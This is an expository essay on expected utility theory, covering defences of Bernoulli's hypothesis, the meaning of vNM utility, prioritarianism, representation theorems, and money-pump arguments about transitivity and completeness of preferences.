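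Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen came to regard the 1955 result as "primarily a representation theorem". They say economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept his criticism without examining it further, while those who took a utilitarian approach made little effort to answer it.

### Weighing one day against another

Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, offers a more direct defence of Bernoulli's hypothesis by extending Harsanyi's theorem from people to times. The principle in the title is, roughly, that if one prospect is at least as good for a person as another at every time in her life, it is at least as good for her overall. The argument can be set out in three steps:

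1. If the prospects for each time satisfy the axioms, and so do those for her whole life, Harsanyi's theorem applies with times in place of people. Her vNM utility for a life is a sum of utilities for its parts.

2. She can also weigh times without gambling, by asking how much better Tuesday must be to make up for a worse Monday. Suppose that these trades give a scale of good, v, which is also a sum over times.

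3. Both sums put all possible lives in the same order. If the quality of each day can vary smoothly, two such sums can differ only in their zero and unit. So u = av + b.

This gives v a source that does not involve risk, and it makes f a straight line. But someone who thinks Simon's caution is reasonable can reject the principle. Suppose a woman has two days ahead, each of which will be good or bad. In prospect P, a coin toss decides whether both days are good or both are bad. In prospect Q, it decides which day is good and which is bad. Each day has an even chance of being good in either prospect, so by the principle P and Q are equally good for her. Yet Q guarantees one good day, while P may leave her with none. If she is cautious about the total good in her life, she will prefer Q.

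The principle therefore rules out the caution in dispute. The argument still makes progress, because people can form an opinion about P and Q without first agreeing on what a unit of good is. Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) considers other replies to Sen that draw on measurement theory. Weymark grants that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think their proposal answers the objection.

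### Whether "well-being" ever had a definite scale

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that when utilitarians wrote about well-being before the 1940s, the word did not pick out one quantity. Her analogy is a team moving cubic packages of several sizes through doorways. Everybody can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide is therefore not a definite question. Similarly, Newton's followers did not separate two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes, and nothing in their usage settled which of them "mass" meant.

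The sensible response in such cases is to choose one meaning and go on. On Greaves's account, Harsanyi did this when he measured well-being by vNM utility, though he should have said so. Given that meaning, his premises imply weighted utilitarianism, and Sen and Weymark's demand for proof that vNM utility is "really" well-being has no definite content. For the same reason, she rejects proposals by Fleurbaey and Mongin to add a second scale of well-being to the theorem, with axioms that tie it to vNM utility. She thinks the added numbers are uninterpreted mathematics until somebody explains what they measure.

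Part of her case is that rival scales are hard to find. She knows of three attempts to construct one without using vNM utility:

- If well-being is happiness, count the distinct levels of happiness between two states.
- If happiness depends on some physical quantity, such as how often certain neurons fire, use that quantity.
- Find aspects of life, such as health and housing, whose contributions to a good life simply add up.

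The third method is like Broome's use of times, but Greaves doubts that health, housing and the rest contribute independently. Under the first two methods, a change that hardly matters to anyone might count as large. vNM utilities at least come from judgements about what is better for a person, so they reflect how much a change matters. Greaves describes her conclusion as tentative.

Alt's scale, built from judgements about improvements, is not one of the three. Greaves could reply that a person who makes such judgements must already have some scale in mind, and that the question is which one. But the judgements may be firmer than her analogy suggests. She accepts as a platitude that a hundred dollars improves a poor person's life more than a comfortable person's, and the French students in Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment gave fairly regular answers to much finer questions. She also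 holds that a new definition may settle what was unsettled but must not make true anything that was false before. If Simon remains confident on reflection that his two improvements are equal, a scale that puts B at 75 fails her test. Her defence is therefore most convincing where people make no such judgements, or change them easily.

### Caution about good and priority for the worse off

Whether Simon can be rationally cautious about good itself depends on what determines amounts of good. If they are determined by how goods are weighed under risk, such caution is impossible, because whatever makes him refuse a gamble is already part of how good its outcomes are. If they are determined in some other way, he can be cautious without violating any axiom, and anyone who thinks him irrational needs a further argument.

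A similar question arises about the distribution of good among people. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes the utilitarian's measure of overall goodness as

G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …,

where each g is one person's well-being. On the priority view, or prioritarianism, benefits matter more the worse off the person who receives them is. Its formula is

G = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + f(g₃) + …,

where f rises ever more slowly.

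If Ruth is replaced with a second person exactly like Simon, the planner's sum is 1.5 when both have B and 1 when one has C and the other A. She gives priority to the worse off if B is worth 50 and is a utilitarian if B is worth 75, but she ranks every arrangement and every lottery the same way on both descriptions. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, questions whether prioritarianism is intelligible. The view requires an amount of good, g, that is distinct from how much that good counts, f(g), and anyone who accepts Broome's account of amounts will find the two hard to tell apart.

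Prioritarians can show the difference by giving up the Pareto condition. Suppose that the best option for Ruth is the one with the highest average v for her, while the planner values A, B and C for anyone at 0, 0.75 and 1. A gamble with a 0.6 chance of C and a 0.4 chance of A is better for Ruth than B, by 60 to 50. The planner scores the gamble at 0.6 and B at 0.75, so she concludes that the gamble is worse overall, although it affects only Ruth. She and a utilitarian therefore disagree about what to do, and no change of scale will remove the disagreement. Many people will think that this counts against the planner. If she keeps all of Harsanyi's premises, she can give priority to the worse off only to the extent that caution about good is already part of what is best for each person. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, defines prioritarianism through risk, without measuring good, and concludes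 that it fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds.

Valuing equality for its own sake is easier to distinguish from a choice of scale. Suppose a coin toss decides what two people have. In the first case, they either both have B or both have C. In the second, one has B and the other has C, and the toss decides which. Each person has the same chances in both cases, so the prioritarian formula gives the cases the same expected value, whatever f is. An egalitarian may prefer the first case because it always leaves the two people equal. Broome uses a pair of alternatives like this to argue that egalitarianism and prioritarianism must sometimes disagree. Fleurbaey (2015), in a paper also called *Equality versus Priority*, replies that some egalitarians and prioritarians may have the same social preferences for different reasons.

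One might still hope to rule out a curved f on the ground that good has no natural unit. Suppose we measure well-being in utils, and then in "shmutils" that are half as large, so that every number doubles. It would be absurd if this changed which distribution was better. Many theorists infer that doubling everyone's well-being can never change the ranking. That would exclude every prioritarian rule that covers lives bad enough to have negative well-being. To see why, choose w so that a gain of 1 for one person exactly makes up for a loss of w to another, when both start at zero:

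f(1) + f(−w) = 2f(0).

If doubling makes no difference, then f(2) + f(−2w) = 2f(0) as well. But f rises ever more slowly, so f(1) is more than the average of f(0) and f(2), and f(−w) is more than the average of f(0) and f(−2w). Adding these gives f(1) + f(−w) > 2f(0), which contradicts the first equation.

Nebel answers that the inference confuses a change of unit with a change in people's lives. Well-being is a quantity like mass, and "2 utils" includes a unit just as "2 kilograms" does. The constants in a formula can have units too. If a tree doubles in height every year, its height after time t is its starting height multiplied by 2^(t/1 year), but this doesn't show that the year is a natural unit of time.

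Nebel was writing about distributions among people, but the point also applies to Simon's attitude to risk. In the exponential formula that fits his choices, f(v) = (9/8) × (1 − 3^(−v/50)), the 50 stands for fifty units of good, so halving the size of the unit changes it to 100 and leaves his choices the same. If B and C actually became twice as good, however, he would want a 0.9 chance of C, instead of 0.75, before giving up B. He can be cautious in this way without believing in a natural unit of good, so the lack of such a unit does not support Bernoulli's hypothesis.

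## Whether the theorem gives a rule to follow or a way to describe preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds whether or not its utilities measure how good outcomes are. Many people therefore take the theorem alone as proof that rational people maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this argument in three premises, adapted from the philosopher Lyle Zynda. For lotteries with known probabilities, they are:

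- Rationality Condition: a rational person's preferences obey the axioms.
- Representability: if a person's preferences obey the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility.
- Reality Condition: if we can represent her in this way, she really does maximise expected utility.

It follows that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility has irrational preferences. Representability is the theorem itself, so the argument depends on the other two premises. The Rationality Condition has to be defended one axiom at a time. The Reality Condition would need a defence even if every axiom were beyond doubt.

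People often overlook the difference between describing preferences and giving a rule to follow. In the forum post *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, Grilo (2025) called all four axioms self-evident and could not see how anyone could reject maximising expected utility in principle. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that if a person obeys the axioms, she can be represented as maximising some utility function, but this does not show that she ought to maximise the expectation of what she actually values. Karthik Tadepalli added that the theorem allows any degree of risk aversion. Grilo then changed "expected value" to "expected utility" in the post, but still rejected risk aversion about welfare, seeing no reason why extra welfare should be worth less as welfare rises.

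That claim is about classical utility, and the theorem does not support it. Suppose Simon values A, B and C at 0, 50 and 100, but is indifferent between B and a gamble with a ¾ chance of C and a ¼ chance of A. He can agree that a unit of good is worth the same wherever it comes and still obey every axiom.

Another commenter, David Mathers, asked whether any behaviour could fail to count as maximising some utility function, and Grilo agreed that the theorem imposes very few constraints. This concedes too much, because although some utilities will fit any single choice, none will fit a walker who takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent but leaves it at home when the chance is 70 per cent.

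### From "can be represented as" to "is"

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Jean Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg (2011, *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*) with the objection to the Reality Condition. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine a man, Jones, with a glass of aged single malt in front of him. Given what he really wants, drinking it has the highest expected utility for him, yet he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. If his preferences as a whole match those of some puritanical maximiser, they obey the axioms. The theorem then assigns him the puritan's utilities, and the argument so far gives no grounds for criticising him.

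Most of their paper is about theorems like Savage's, which also derive degrees of belief, but Jones's case involves only utilities, so it also applies to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

One might doubt that Jones is possible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who gets out of bed because his sense of duty is stronger than his desire to stay there. If he got up, the claim that his desire to stay was stronger would be unintelligible without further explanation. This is good reason to think that people's choices cannot be entirely independent of what they want. But it supports a link between choices and the order of a person's desires, while the Reality Condition needs a link between choices and the exact spacing of the numbers. Simon's preferences are intelligible if B is worth 50 to him and he dislikes risk.

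Meacham and Weisberg discuss a premise that would close the gap, which they call Representation Accuracy. The premise is that if a person's preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions, the functions the theorem provides describe her actual beliefs and desires. They argue that this is unjustified as a claim about psychology and uninteresting as a definition.

Read as a psychological claim, the premise is about people whose preferences obey every axiom. Experiments suggest that real people regularly violate the axioms, so nobody has evidence about how such orderly preferences would arise. They might come from weighing utilities by probabilities, or from some other process that leads to the same choices. Meacham and Weisberg compare the premise to the claim that if humans were perfect utilitarians, they would be free of bodily desires. Such people might lack those desires, but they might instead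 have an indomitable will or feel like a close friend of every sentient being.

If the premise is a definition, it is automatically true. Cozic and Hill (2015), in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*, examine this use of the theorems to define the concepts of decision theory. But defining utility this way means that "maximise expected utility" is no longer advice, because anyone who has utilities in the defined sense already maximises their expectation, and anyone who violates the axioms has no utilities to maximise. We could instead tell people to acquire utilities, but this would not help the walker decide about her umbrella today.

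The definition also separates utility from desire in the ordinary sense. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. We can still assign them utilities if we suppose that they get great satisfaction from a good bargain. Meacham and Weisberg object that if utility reflects every impulse and habit in this way, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

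A defender could reply that scientists often replace a vague everyday notion with a precise one. Rudolf Carnap held that such a replacement should be simple, precise, fruitful, and similar to the original notion. Meacham and Weisberg think that the defined utilities are simple and precise but neither fruitful nor similar to the original, because people who sometimes violate the axioms would have no utilities at all. Most people may have utilities approximately, but prospect theory and its relatives predict choices better than expected utility does, so if approximate fit is the standard, we should take our account of desire from those theories.

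The last option for a defender of the argument is to conclude only that rational people act as if they maximised expected utility. This weaker conclusion follows from the first two premises alone, and it requires nothing of people beyond the axioms, which the defender assumed at the start.

### Other formulas for the same preferences

The Reality Condition has a further problem, which is that expected utility is only one of many formulas that fit. Let u be a person's vNM utility and define a new number for each outcome, w = e^u. For a lottery with outcomes o₁, …, oₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

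w(o₁)^p₁ × w(o₂)^p₂ × … × w(oₙ)^pₙ = e^(p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)).

The left-hand side is the probability-weighted geometric mean of w, and the exponent on the right is the lottery's expected utility. Since e^x increases with x, the lottery with the higher expected utility also has the higher geometric mean. Anyone who maximises the average of u therefore also maximises the geometric mean of w.

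For Simon, u is 0, 0.75 and 1. The table gives four descriptions of his preferences and applies each to two gambles between A and C, one with a 0.7 chance of C and the other with a 0.8 chance.

| Numbers for A, B and C | How to combine them | 0.7 chance of C | B for certain | 0.8 chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.75, 1 | Average | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 20, 95, 120 | Average | 90 | 95 | 100 |
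| 1, 2.12, 2.72 | Geometric mean | 2.01 | 2.12 | 2.23 |
| 0, 50, 100 | −50 log₃ of the average of 3^(−v/50) | 44.3 | 50 | 56.5 |

In every row, B ranks above the first gamble and below the second. The second row changes only the zero and the unit. The third uses w. The fourth uses the amounts of good that Simon himself recognises, with a formula derived from the exponential f that fits his caution. For each gamble, it gives the sure amount of v that he would find exactly as good.

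The choice between the formulas is a convention, but the numbers have to match the formula, which is why squaring Simon's utilities before averaging them put his options in the wrong order. With geometric means, we can multiply every w by a positive constant and raise every w to a positive power, instead of choosing a zero and a unit.

Some facts are the same in every row. On the u scale, Simon's indifference at a ¾ chance of C places B three quarters of the way from A to C. On the w scale, it means that log w rises three quarters as much from A to B as from A to C. If he were indifferent at ½ instead, changing the zero, unit or formula would not hide the difference, because the pattern of his preferences is a fact about him.

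Zynda made a similar point about degrees of belief. Suppose we replace every probability p with 9p + 1, so that certainty becomes 10 and impossibility becomes 1. We then value a lottery by multiplying each outcome's utility by its new number, subtracting that utility once, and adding the results. B scores 10 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 6.75, and the 0.8 chance of C scores 8.2 × 1 − 1 = 7.2, since A contributes nothing. Each score is nine times the expected utility, so the order of the lotteries stays the same, although the new numbers break the laws of probability.

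These may be rival accounts of what goes on in a person's mind, or one account in different notation. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, draws a comparison with measuring length. Rods of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end make 5 metres. If we write 10^m for a length of m metres, we multiply instead of adding, and 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 describes the same rods. Elliott proposes that two decision theories are equivalent if we can convert each independent quantity in one into its counterpart in the other, value by value, without changing the resulting preferences. Averages of u and geometric means of w pass this test, and so does Zynda's example.

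On Elliott's view, two people can have the same preferences but different psychologies. One might have distorted degrees of belief and an attitude to risk that exactly cancels the distortion, while the other has neither. They would still make all the same choices.

Elliott's other example from physics suggests that the dispute about Simon isn't just a matter of notation, even if formulas partly are. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched. The formula looks different if we measure length on the multiplying scale, but people still had to discover the law by testing springs. Likewise, if people's judgements of improvement are reliable, whether Bernoulli's hypothesis holds depends on the person, and changing the notation can't make it true of Simon.

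This affects a reply to the objection that Zynda suggested and the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses. The reply would defend the Reality Condition by suggesting that facts independent of preference may show which representation is right. For utility, the obvious candidates are the judgements of improvement that Alt used. By those judgements, the right representation of Simon is the one in the last row of the table, where he does not maximise an average. So if "utility" means the quantity that these judgements measure, the Reality Condition is false of him.

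### Can a higher expected utility be a reason?

Johanna Thoma, in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, divides theorists into constructivists and realists about utility. Constructivists, such as Savage, treat utilities as a convenient way to summarise preferences. Realists think utilities measure something psychologically real, such as the strength of a person's desires, which exists before her preferences between lotteries and helps to explain them.

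Thoma gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The boat has a 50 per cent chance of being seaworthy. A year on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200 for her, a year on a storm-damaged one 20, and staying at home 100. Going therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go.

A realist can take this at face value. She looks inward, finds how strongly she wants each outcome, and calculates a result she may not have expected. To a constructivist, the three utilities already mean that she would be indifferent between the boat and home if the chance of a sound boat were (100 − 20)/(200 − 20), or 4/9. The actual chance is higher, at 50 per cent, so the utilities already represent her as preferring the boat. On this view, the boat's higher expected utility cannot be why she prefers it, which is the reason Luce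 and Raiffa gave for not explaining preferences by vNM utilities.

Thoma concludes that, for constructivists, the instruction to maximise expected utility in one way makes no sense. They usually interpret it as an instruction to have preferences that obey the axioms. On that reading, decision theory is about whether a person's aims are coherent rather than how to achieve them.

Constructivists can still use the calculation. The would-be sailor may have settled on 4/9 in a calm moment by comparing simple gambles. If she later faces a decision with dozens of possible outcomes, she can work out expected utilities to see what her earlier judgements imply. When she then says that an option's expected utility is higher, she means that, by exchanges she already accepts, it amounts to a better chance of something she wants, which is a real reason to choose it.

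This only works while she stands by the earlier judgements. Suppose she finds that she would rather stay at home when the chance of a sound boat is 50 per cent. This conflicts with her 4/9, but the calculation does not settle which judgement she should revise. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, raises this difficulty for any attempt to derive utilities from some of a person's preferences and use them to correct the rest, since it is not obvious why the first group should take priority.

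The philosopher David Velleman offers constructivists a different kind of reason. According to Thoma, he argues that maximising expected utility makes a person more intelligible to herself and others, because one utility function sums up all her preferences. That may be a reason to obey the axioms, but it applies equally to Ruth, who is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, and to Simon, so it does not favour any particular attitude to risk.

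For realists, by contrast, a higher expected utility can be a reason to choose an option, because utility measures something that the person cares about apart from her choices between gambles. Realists also don't need the theorem to make sense of the rule to maximise expected utility, and they can criticise someone for breaking it even if her preferences violate the axioms. But as Thoma notes, they need an argument that rational people should follow this rule. The long-run argument for averaging strengths of desire does not cover decisions that people face only once, so realists have to explain why anyone should average in those cases.

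Richard Pettigrew's argument, which Thoma also describes, is an attempt to explain it. If utility covers everything a person cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much of it an option will bring. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that estimates other than expected values are worse in a definite sense. Consider a gamble that pays 100 units of v or nothing. Somebody puts the chance of winning at 0.6 but estimates the payoff at only 0.5 of the prize. Measure her inaccuracy by adding the squares of her two errors. If she had put both numbers at 0.55, she would have been more accurate whatever happened:

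| Result | Estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 | Estimates of 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| Loses | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The two numbers must be equal to avoid this defect. So if the chance is 0.6, the estimate of the payoff should be 60 units, which is the expected value.

Simon can accept all of this. He estimates that the gamble will bring him 60 units and B 50, and he still prefers B because the gamble may leave him with nothing. Pettigrew could answer that if Simon cares about that risk, his utilities should already reflect it, and would then no longer be 0, 50 and 100. But the risk is a feature of the whole gamble, and it is not clear that it belongs to any one outcome. The argument establishes how to estimate a quantity, but it needs a further premise to show that only the estimate matters.

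### Wedgwood's expected goodness

Both constructivists and most realists start from what a person wants. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, calls such theories "neo-Humean" and asks why our preferences should determine what we ought to do, when we can sometimes resist them. He proposes a "neo-Aristotelian" alternative, on which a rational choice maximises a certain kind of expected objective goodness.

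Wedgwood's main argument is that the neo-Humean view fails by its own standards. He separates structure axioms, which require a person to rank everything in a very rich set of prospects, from coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence, which require her rankings to fit together. Someone who ranked only a few prospects could still maximise the expectation of a real quantity, so a realist can do without the structure axioms, but then cannot use the theorem to prove that she maximises it. A constructivist needs all the axioms, because on that view having a utility function consists in satisfying them. Wedgwood argues that if preferences are the kind of mental state neo-Humeans take them to be, rationality does not require people to satisfy the structure axioms, or even the coherence axioms.

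We can easily define "preference" so that the coherence axioms hold, for instance by stipulating that preferring one option to another means expecting more money from it. Such preferences are transitive and independent because expected values are. But if a rational person always chose what she preferred in this sense, she would pay any price for the St Petersburg game and never buy insurance for more than its expected payout. Wedgwood concludes that a definition of preference has to keep its connection with rational choice. He thinks an interpretation in terms of expected goodness can do so and also satisfy the important axioms.

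This gives the chooser a reason of the right kind, since "it can be expected to do more good" does not merely restate her preference. It also reverses the order of justification, since her preferences obey the axioms because she averages goodness. The axioms therefore cannot also be the reason to average it, and Wedgwood does not claim that they are. He assumes from the start that rational choices maximise some expectation of some value, and argues about which value that is. On that assumption, if B is worth 50 units of goodness, Simon must give it up for a 0.6 chance of C, but Simon would dispute the assumption.

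### Easwaran's defence without a representation theorem

Easwaran tries to justify the averaging. He observes that, on the orthodox view, preferences agree with expected utilities by conceptual necessity, so this agreement cannot be a norm. He instead treats probabilities and utilities as given and asks which preferences they require. He starts from a weak principle of dominance, on which one ought to prefer one option to another if it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. He then adds cases where one ought to be indifferent, and checks that they never conflict with dominance. If a person ought to prefer X to Y and be indifferent between Y and Z, she ought to prefer X to Z, so each required indifference adds to the preferences she ought to have.

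The most important of these indifferences is trade-off equivalence. Suppose X is better than Y in some states and worse in others, the two sets of states are equally probable, and the gains and losses are all the same size. Then one ought to be indifferent between X and Y.

We can apply this to Simon's choice between B and a 0.6 chance of C. The gamble is equivalent to drawing one of ten equally likely tickets, six worth 100 units of v and four worth nothing.

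1. Take 20 units from one of the winning tickets and add 20 to one of the losing tickets. By trade-off equivalence, the new gamble is exactly as good as the old one.

2. Do this twelve times, so that each winning ticket gives up 20 units twice and each losing ticket receives 20 units three times. Every ticket now pays 60.

3. B is worth 50 whichever ticket comes up. By dominance, 60 on every ticket is better than B, so the original gamble is better too.

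The steps pass through gambles that nobody will ever offer Simon. This doesn't undermine Easwaran's claim, which is about the preferences people ought to have if they consider such options. If probabilities and utilities are numerical, dominance and trade-off equivalence together yield every preference that expected utility theory does between options with finite expected values. They also rank some options that the usual formula cannot. For example, they rank the St Petersburg game with one unit of utility added to every prize above the ordinary game, though both may have infinite expected utility.

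The argument applies to a single choice and does not assume that anyone should average. Whether it should persuade Simon depends on trade-off equivalence. In the simplest case, this principle requires him to be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, because the gamble is equally likely to turn out 50 units better or 50 units worse than B. Simon has a clear reason to reject the principle, since he thinks the possible loss matters more than the possible gain. Anyone who was unsure whether to side with Ruth or Simon will be equally unsure about trade-off equivalence.

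If we measure gains and losses by his vNM utility instead, he satisfies trade-off equivalence because we chose those utilities to fit his preferences. Satisfying it therefore gives him no new reason to have those preferences. Easwaran does not claim to have a sufficient argument against the orthodox view, and suggests that a modified version of his own theory could allow for sensitivity to risk.

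## Whether rational preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous

Ruth and Simon disagree about risk, but both obey all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The argument from the theorem assumes that every rational person obeys them. Independence is the most disputed axiom, but philosophers have also described apparently reasonable people who violate transitivity, completeness or continuity.

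### The self-torturer and Temkin's cars

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It starts at zero and has a thousand higher settings. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it alone, but he can never turn it down. He feels no difference between one setting and the next, so each week he would rather have the money. At the top setting, however, he is in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at zero. His preferences form a cycle, because he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers zero to the top one.

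Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, suggests that people can tell such options apart by comparing each with a third. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can distinguish one from three. The drinker can then tell one lump from two, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three. Similarly, Quinn's man may feel no difference between settings 500 and 501, yet find that setting 520 hurts more than 500 but no more than 501. This would be evidence that the step from 500 to 501 did him some harm.

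If the harms of the steps add up, and so do the benefits of the payments, at least one step must harm him more than $10,000 benefits him. Otherwise he would not want to give back all the money to undo all thousand steps. But someone who accepts the circular preferences will deny that the harm of the whole series is the sum of the harms of its steps.

Larry Temkin (2012) gives a general reason for denying transitivity, namely that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three cars. A buyer may care most about speed when comparing A with B, safety when comparing B with C, and beauty when comparing C with A. Even if B is at least as fast as A, and C at least as safe as B, C may be less beautiful than A. Temkin also describes a long series of pains, each slightly milder than the one before but lasting much longer.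 Many people think every step makes things worse, because neighbouring pains differ mainly in length. Yet they also think the first pain, years of torture, is worse than the last, a mild irritation throughout an enormously long life.

Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, anyone who denies that Ann is taller than Carl has misunderstood the word "taller". On this view, a fully described car is equally desirable whatever the buyer compares it with, and if the comparison changes how she sees the car, the description should include that change. But Temkin can accept this point about meaning and still claim that people may have most reason to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

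### Paying to keep what you have

The money pump argument is about choice rather than meaning. Gustafsson's example is a candidate for a university job in 1955 who has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The dean could also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank is worth a little less pay, but she prefers C to A because it pays much more.

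The dean offers to replace A with C for $20, and she pays. He then offers to replace C with B for $20, and B with A for another $20, and she accepts both times. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the offers.

She can escape if she knows the three offers in advance. She can see that if she reaches the last one, she will accept it and end up with A, $60 poorer. So at the second offer she is choosing between keeping C and getting A at a loss, and she keeps C. She therefore pays the dean once, for a contract she prefers to A.

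Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which works even against someone who plans ahead. That person starts with A, and the dean stops making offers as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A and pays $20 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets B | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets C | She keeps A and pays nothing |

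She would accept offer 3, because she prefers C to A. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At offer 1 she is choosing between B and A at a cost of $20. She pays as long as $20 is too little to reverse her preference for A over B. She could have kept the same contract for nothing by declining three times. With a longer series of offers, the dean could extract more than a million dollars.

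The candidate may object that paying was sensible because she knew she would not decline offer 3. Gustafsson agrees, but blames the preferences that put her in this position. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free, and that a person's rationality cannot depend on her luck. So if her preferences would force her to pay in some possible situation, it does not matter that she will probably never meet such a dean. She could instead resolve at the start to decline every offer, but at offer 3 she would then have to keep A while preferring C.

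This is a strong argument against having cyclic preferences, but a weaker one against Temkin, whose claim is about value. If value were cyclic, anyone who judged it accurately would be open to exploitation, which would be unfortunate but would not show that she had judged wrongly.

Transitivity also covers ties, where the dean's method fails. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. She has no cycle of strict preferences to exploit. Gustafsson creates one by assuming that a small difference in price breaks a tie. She then prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents.

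He admits that this assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. Someone might claim to be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston that costs $1, while preferring the free Boston trip to the $1 one. The assumption rules out her preferences without further argument. But it is also doubtful that "indifferent" is the right word for her.

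No utility function can fit a cycle, but Fishburn showed in 1982 that a weaker formula can. It gives each pair of outcomes a number φ(x, y) for how strongly a person prefers x to y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). She prefers lottery L to lottery M if the average of φ is positive when we draw a prize from each independently. If φ(x, y) is always u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) are all 1, her preferences form a cycle, and she is indifferent between any one of the contracts and a lottery that gives each of them a one-third chance. She also violates independence, so the formula preserves much less than the original theorem.

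### Options that someone cannot rank

Whether people must have complete preferences depends on what a preference is. Completeness is a substantive requirement if a preference is a judgement, but trivial if it is a disposition to choose, because a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* mentions the similar conflict between patriotism and pacifism, and points out that people in such conflicts may lack both a definite preference and insight into what they prefer.

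Many philosophers think that rationality restricts only the judgements a person actually makes, and doesn't require her to make more. Most decision theorists accept Richard Jeffrey's compromise, which allows gaps in her preferences if she could fill them without violating the other requirements. Gustafsson thinks completeness is less demanding than it looks. A person can have a complete ranking if she would rank any two options when she compared them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. On this account, she has a gap only if she would compare two options and still rank neither at least as high as the other.

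The usual evidence for such gaps is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a traveller prefers neither Austin nor Boston. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the Austin trip should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete. The argument relies on the premise Gustafsson used, that a small sum breaks ties, and people who accept that premise in the coffee example should accept it here too.

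Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, doubts that people like the traveller always have a ranking they don't know about. People torn between a well-paid career near their family and work they love do not always seem to have a hidden answer that more thought or psychoanalysis would reveal. Introspection can't prove that no answer exists, but defenders of completeness have to claim that there is always one, and such cases give no sign of it.

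### Trading from A+ to B to A

A traveller with a gap in her preferences also seems open to exploitation. Let A be a trip to Austin, A+ the same trip with an extra dollar, and B a trip to Boston. She prefers A+ to A but can compare neither with B. Suppose she has A+ and somebody offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. If he then offers her A for B, she may accept again, which would leave her a dollar worse off than when she started.

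Unlike the job candidate, she did not have to accept either offer. She can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+, she would refuse A and go to Boston.

Gustafsson rejects the policy. When she has to choose between A and B, A+ is no longer available, so he thinks it should matter to her no more than any other sunk cost. He thinks her mistake was the first swap, which might lead to something worse than A+ and could not lead to anything she preferred to it. He argues that rationality requires enough caution to refuse such swaps.

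Caution prevents the simple trade, but Gustafsson constructs a series of offers that exploits this caution. The traveller starts with a free trip to Austin, and a difference of a dollar or two does not settle the comparison between Austin and Boston for her.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin, at a cost of $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Austin, at a cost of $2 | She gets offer 3 |
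| 3 | Boston, free | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Boston, at a cost of $1 | Austin, free |

At offer 4 she might choose either trip. Declining offer 3 therefore cannot get her anything she prefers to free Boston, and might leave her with Boston at a cost of $1, so she would cautiously accept offer 3. At offer 2 she would therefore be choosing between Austin at a cost of $2 and free Boston, and might choose either. Declining offer 1 cannot get her anything she prefers to Austin at a cost of $1, and might leave her with Austin at a cost of $2. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $1 for a trip she already had.

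The policy also protects her from this scheme. If she has declined offer 1, she will refuse to pay $2 for Austin, because she has turned down the same trip for $1. If she has declined free Boston, she will refuse to pay $1 for it. She can therefore decline offer 1 knowing that she will end up with a free trip to one city or the other.

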